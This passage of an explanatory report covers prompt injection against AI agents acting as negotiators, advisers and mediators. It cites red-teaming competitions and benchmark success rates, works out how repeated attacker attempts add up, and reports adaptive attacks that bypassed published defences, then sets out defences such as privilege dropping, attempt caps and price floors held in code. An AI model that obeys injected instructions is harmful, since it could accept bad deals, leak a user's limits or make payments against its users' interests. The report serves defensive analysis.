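The July and later tests may have used different attacks, which could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point between them, but not one as large as 2% versus 94%. Someone who chooses a cheap open model for a negotiating agent may lose more security than any filter can restore.

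A model's robustness also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 5 later resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tried, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

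These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes a forbidden action, and none has the model bargain over a price. *FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, comes closer to testing advice, with tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. It also claims to have the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but this conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

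Defences look weaker in public competitions because people keep inventing new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, about 3% of the time. When the organisers built a test from the collected attacks, those attacks succeeded almost every time against all the agents tested.

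In the later competition, attackers made 272,000 attempts and beat each of the 13 models at least once. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks developed on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A counterpart who doesn't know which model he faces would therefore do best to practise on a robust one.

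Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, have easily bypassed published defences whose papers reported no successful attacks.

### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each independent attempt, and the calculation is the same as for a shopping agent's chance of meeting a planted description. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. At 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, reaching 50% would take about 350 attempts.

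Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on one task out of ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on the weak task, which is one task in ten, so the overall success rate is about 10%. If every task had the same 1% chance per attempt, it would be about 63%.

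This is less reassuring when an attacker sends one message to many people, because the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent.

Limiting the number of attempts is a defence. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack and the failures may reveal him early. A negotiating platform could end a conversation after two attempted acceptances below the floor. Limiting attempts is harder for an adviser, whose user may paste in a counterpart's tenth email without knowing that the previous nine also contained attacks.

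### Whether anyone can solve the problem

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it. SQL injection caused a long run of breaches before better defaults spread, and he fears a repeat because companies are now adding language models to most applications. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

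Some developers sounded more optimistic in 2026. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, whom Willison quoted in July, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and very hard to attack successfully. The Decoder went further in its headline, suggesting that the model may have solved the problem in browsers. Cherny's statement is narrower and doesn't contradict David C's, because a model can be very hard to attack and still offer no guarantee.

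The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a solution. One successful attack in 500 attempts may be an acceptable risk for an email assistant with a few users, as it is for many other kinds of software. The same rate may be intolerable for a company that negotiates thousands of contracts against opponents who can keep trying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

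CaMeL shows that "never" is too strong for some attacks. If the planning model doesn't read the landlord's lease, nothing in the lease can add a payment to the plan, however cleverly it is worded. This protection comes from the system's design, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising attacks. David C's claim is about what happens inside a model, and he too recommends safeguards outside it. Both positions mostly agree that, in practice, a model that might be fooled should be contained.

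Training is a less promising defence against false claims. It could make a model more suspicious of five convenient rents in a landlord's document, but the model, like a person faced with a well-prepared lie, would have to check other sources to find out whether the rents were real.

### Matching defences to roles

David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applying the rule to negotiators, advisers and mediators shows how much each depends on protection outside the model.

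| Role | Most useful defences | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating agent | A secret price floor in code, a cap on attempts, payments only to approved accounts | A poor deal above the floor, or a revealing remark |
| Adviser | No way to send data out, a visible source for every fact, a second source for important ones | Believable false information |
| Mediator | Separate sessions, limits compared by a fixed program, named sources for claims | A biased proposal within both limits |

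**The negotiating agent** reads the buyer's messages, so under the rule it should have only the buyer's privileges, which include making offers but not accepting them for the owner. The model could therefore conduct the conversation while a separate program holds the owner's minimum price and her authority to sell. Of the three roles, this one benefits most from limits in code, because its worst mistakes are actions that code can block.

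**The adviser** needs few privileges. Blocking its outward channels protects Mara's limit, and a system like CaMeL protects her bank account if she lets the assistant make payments. Neither improves the advice, because for that she needs to know where its facts came from and compare the landlord's rent figures with a source he doesn't control. A more robust model would help against planted commands, but much less against planted figures.

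**The mediator** fits the rule worst. Once it has read Tom's invoice, it should have only Tom's privileges, and Tom has no right to know Nora's limit. A single model that reads both sides' confidential information therefore breaks the rule from its first private session. Separate sessions or secure computation can keep the limits apart, but the mediator then misses some of the trades it could find with full knowledge. If a party needs a mediator that can look for such trades, the safest course with present models is to tell it what matters most to her without revealing her exact limit.
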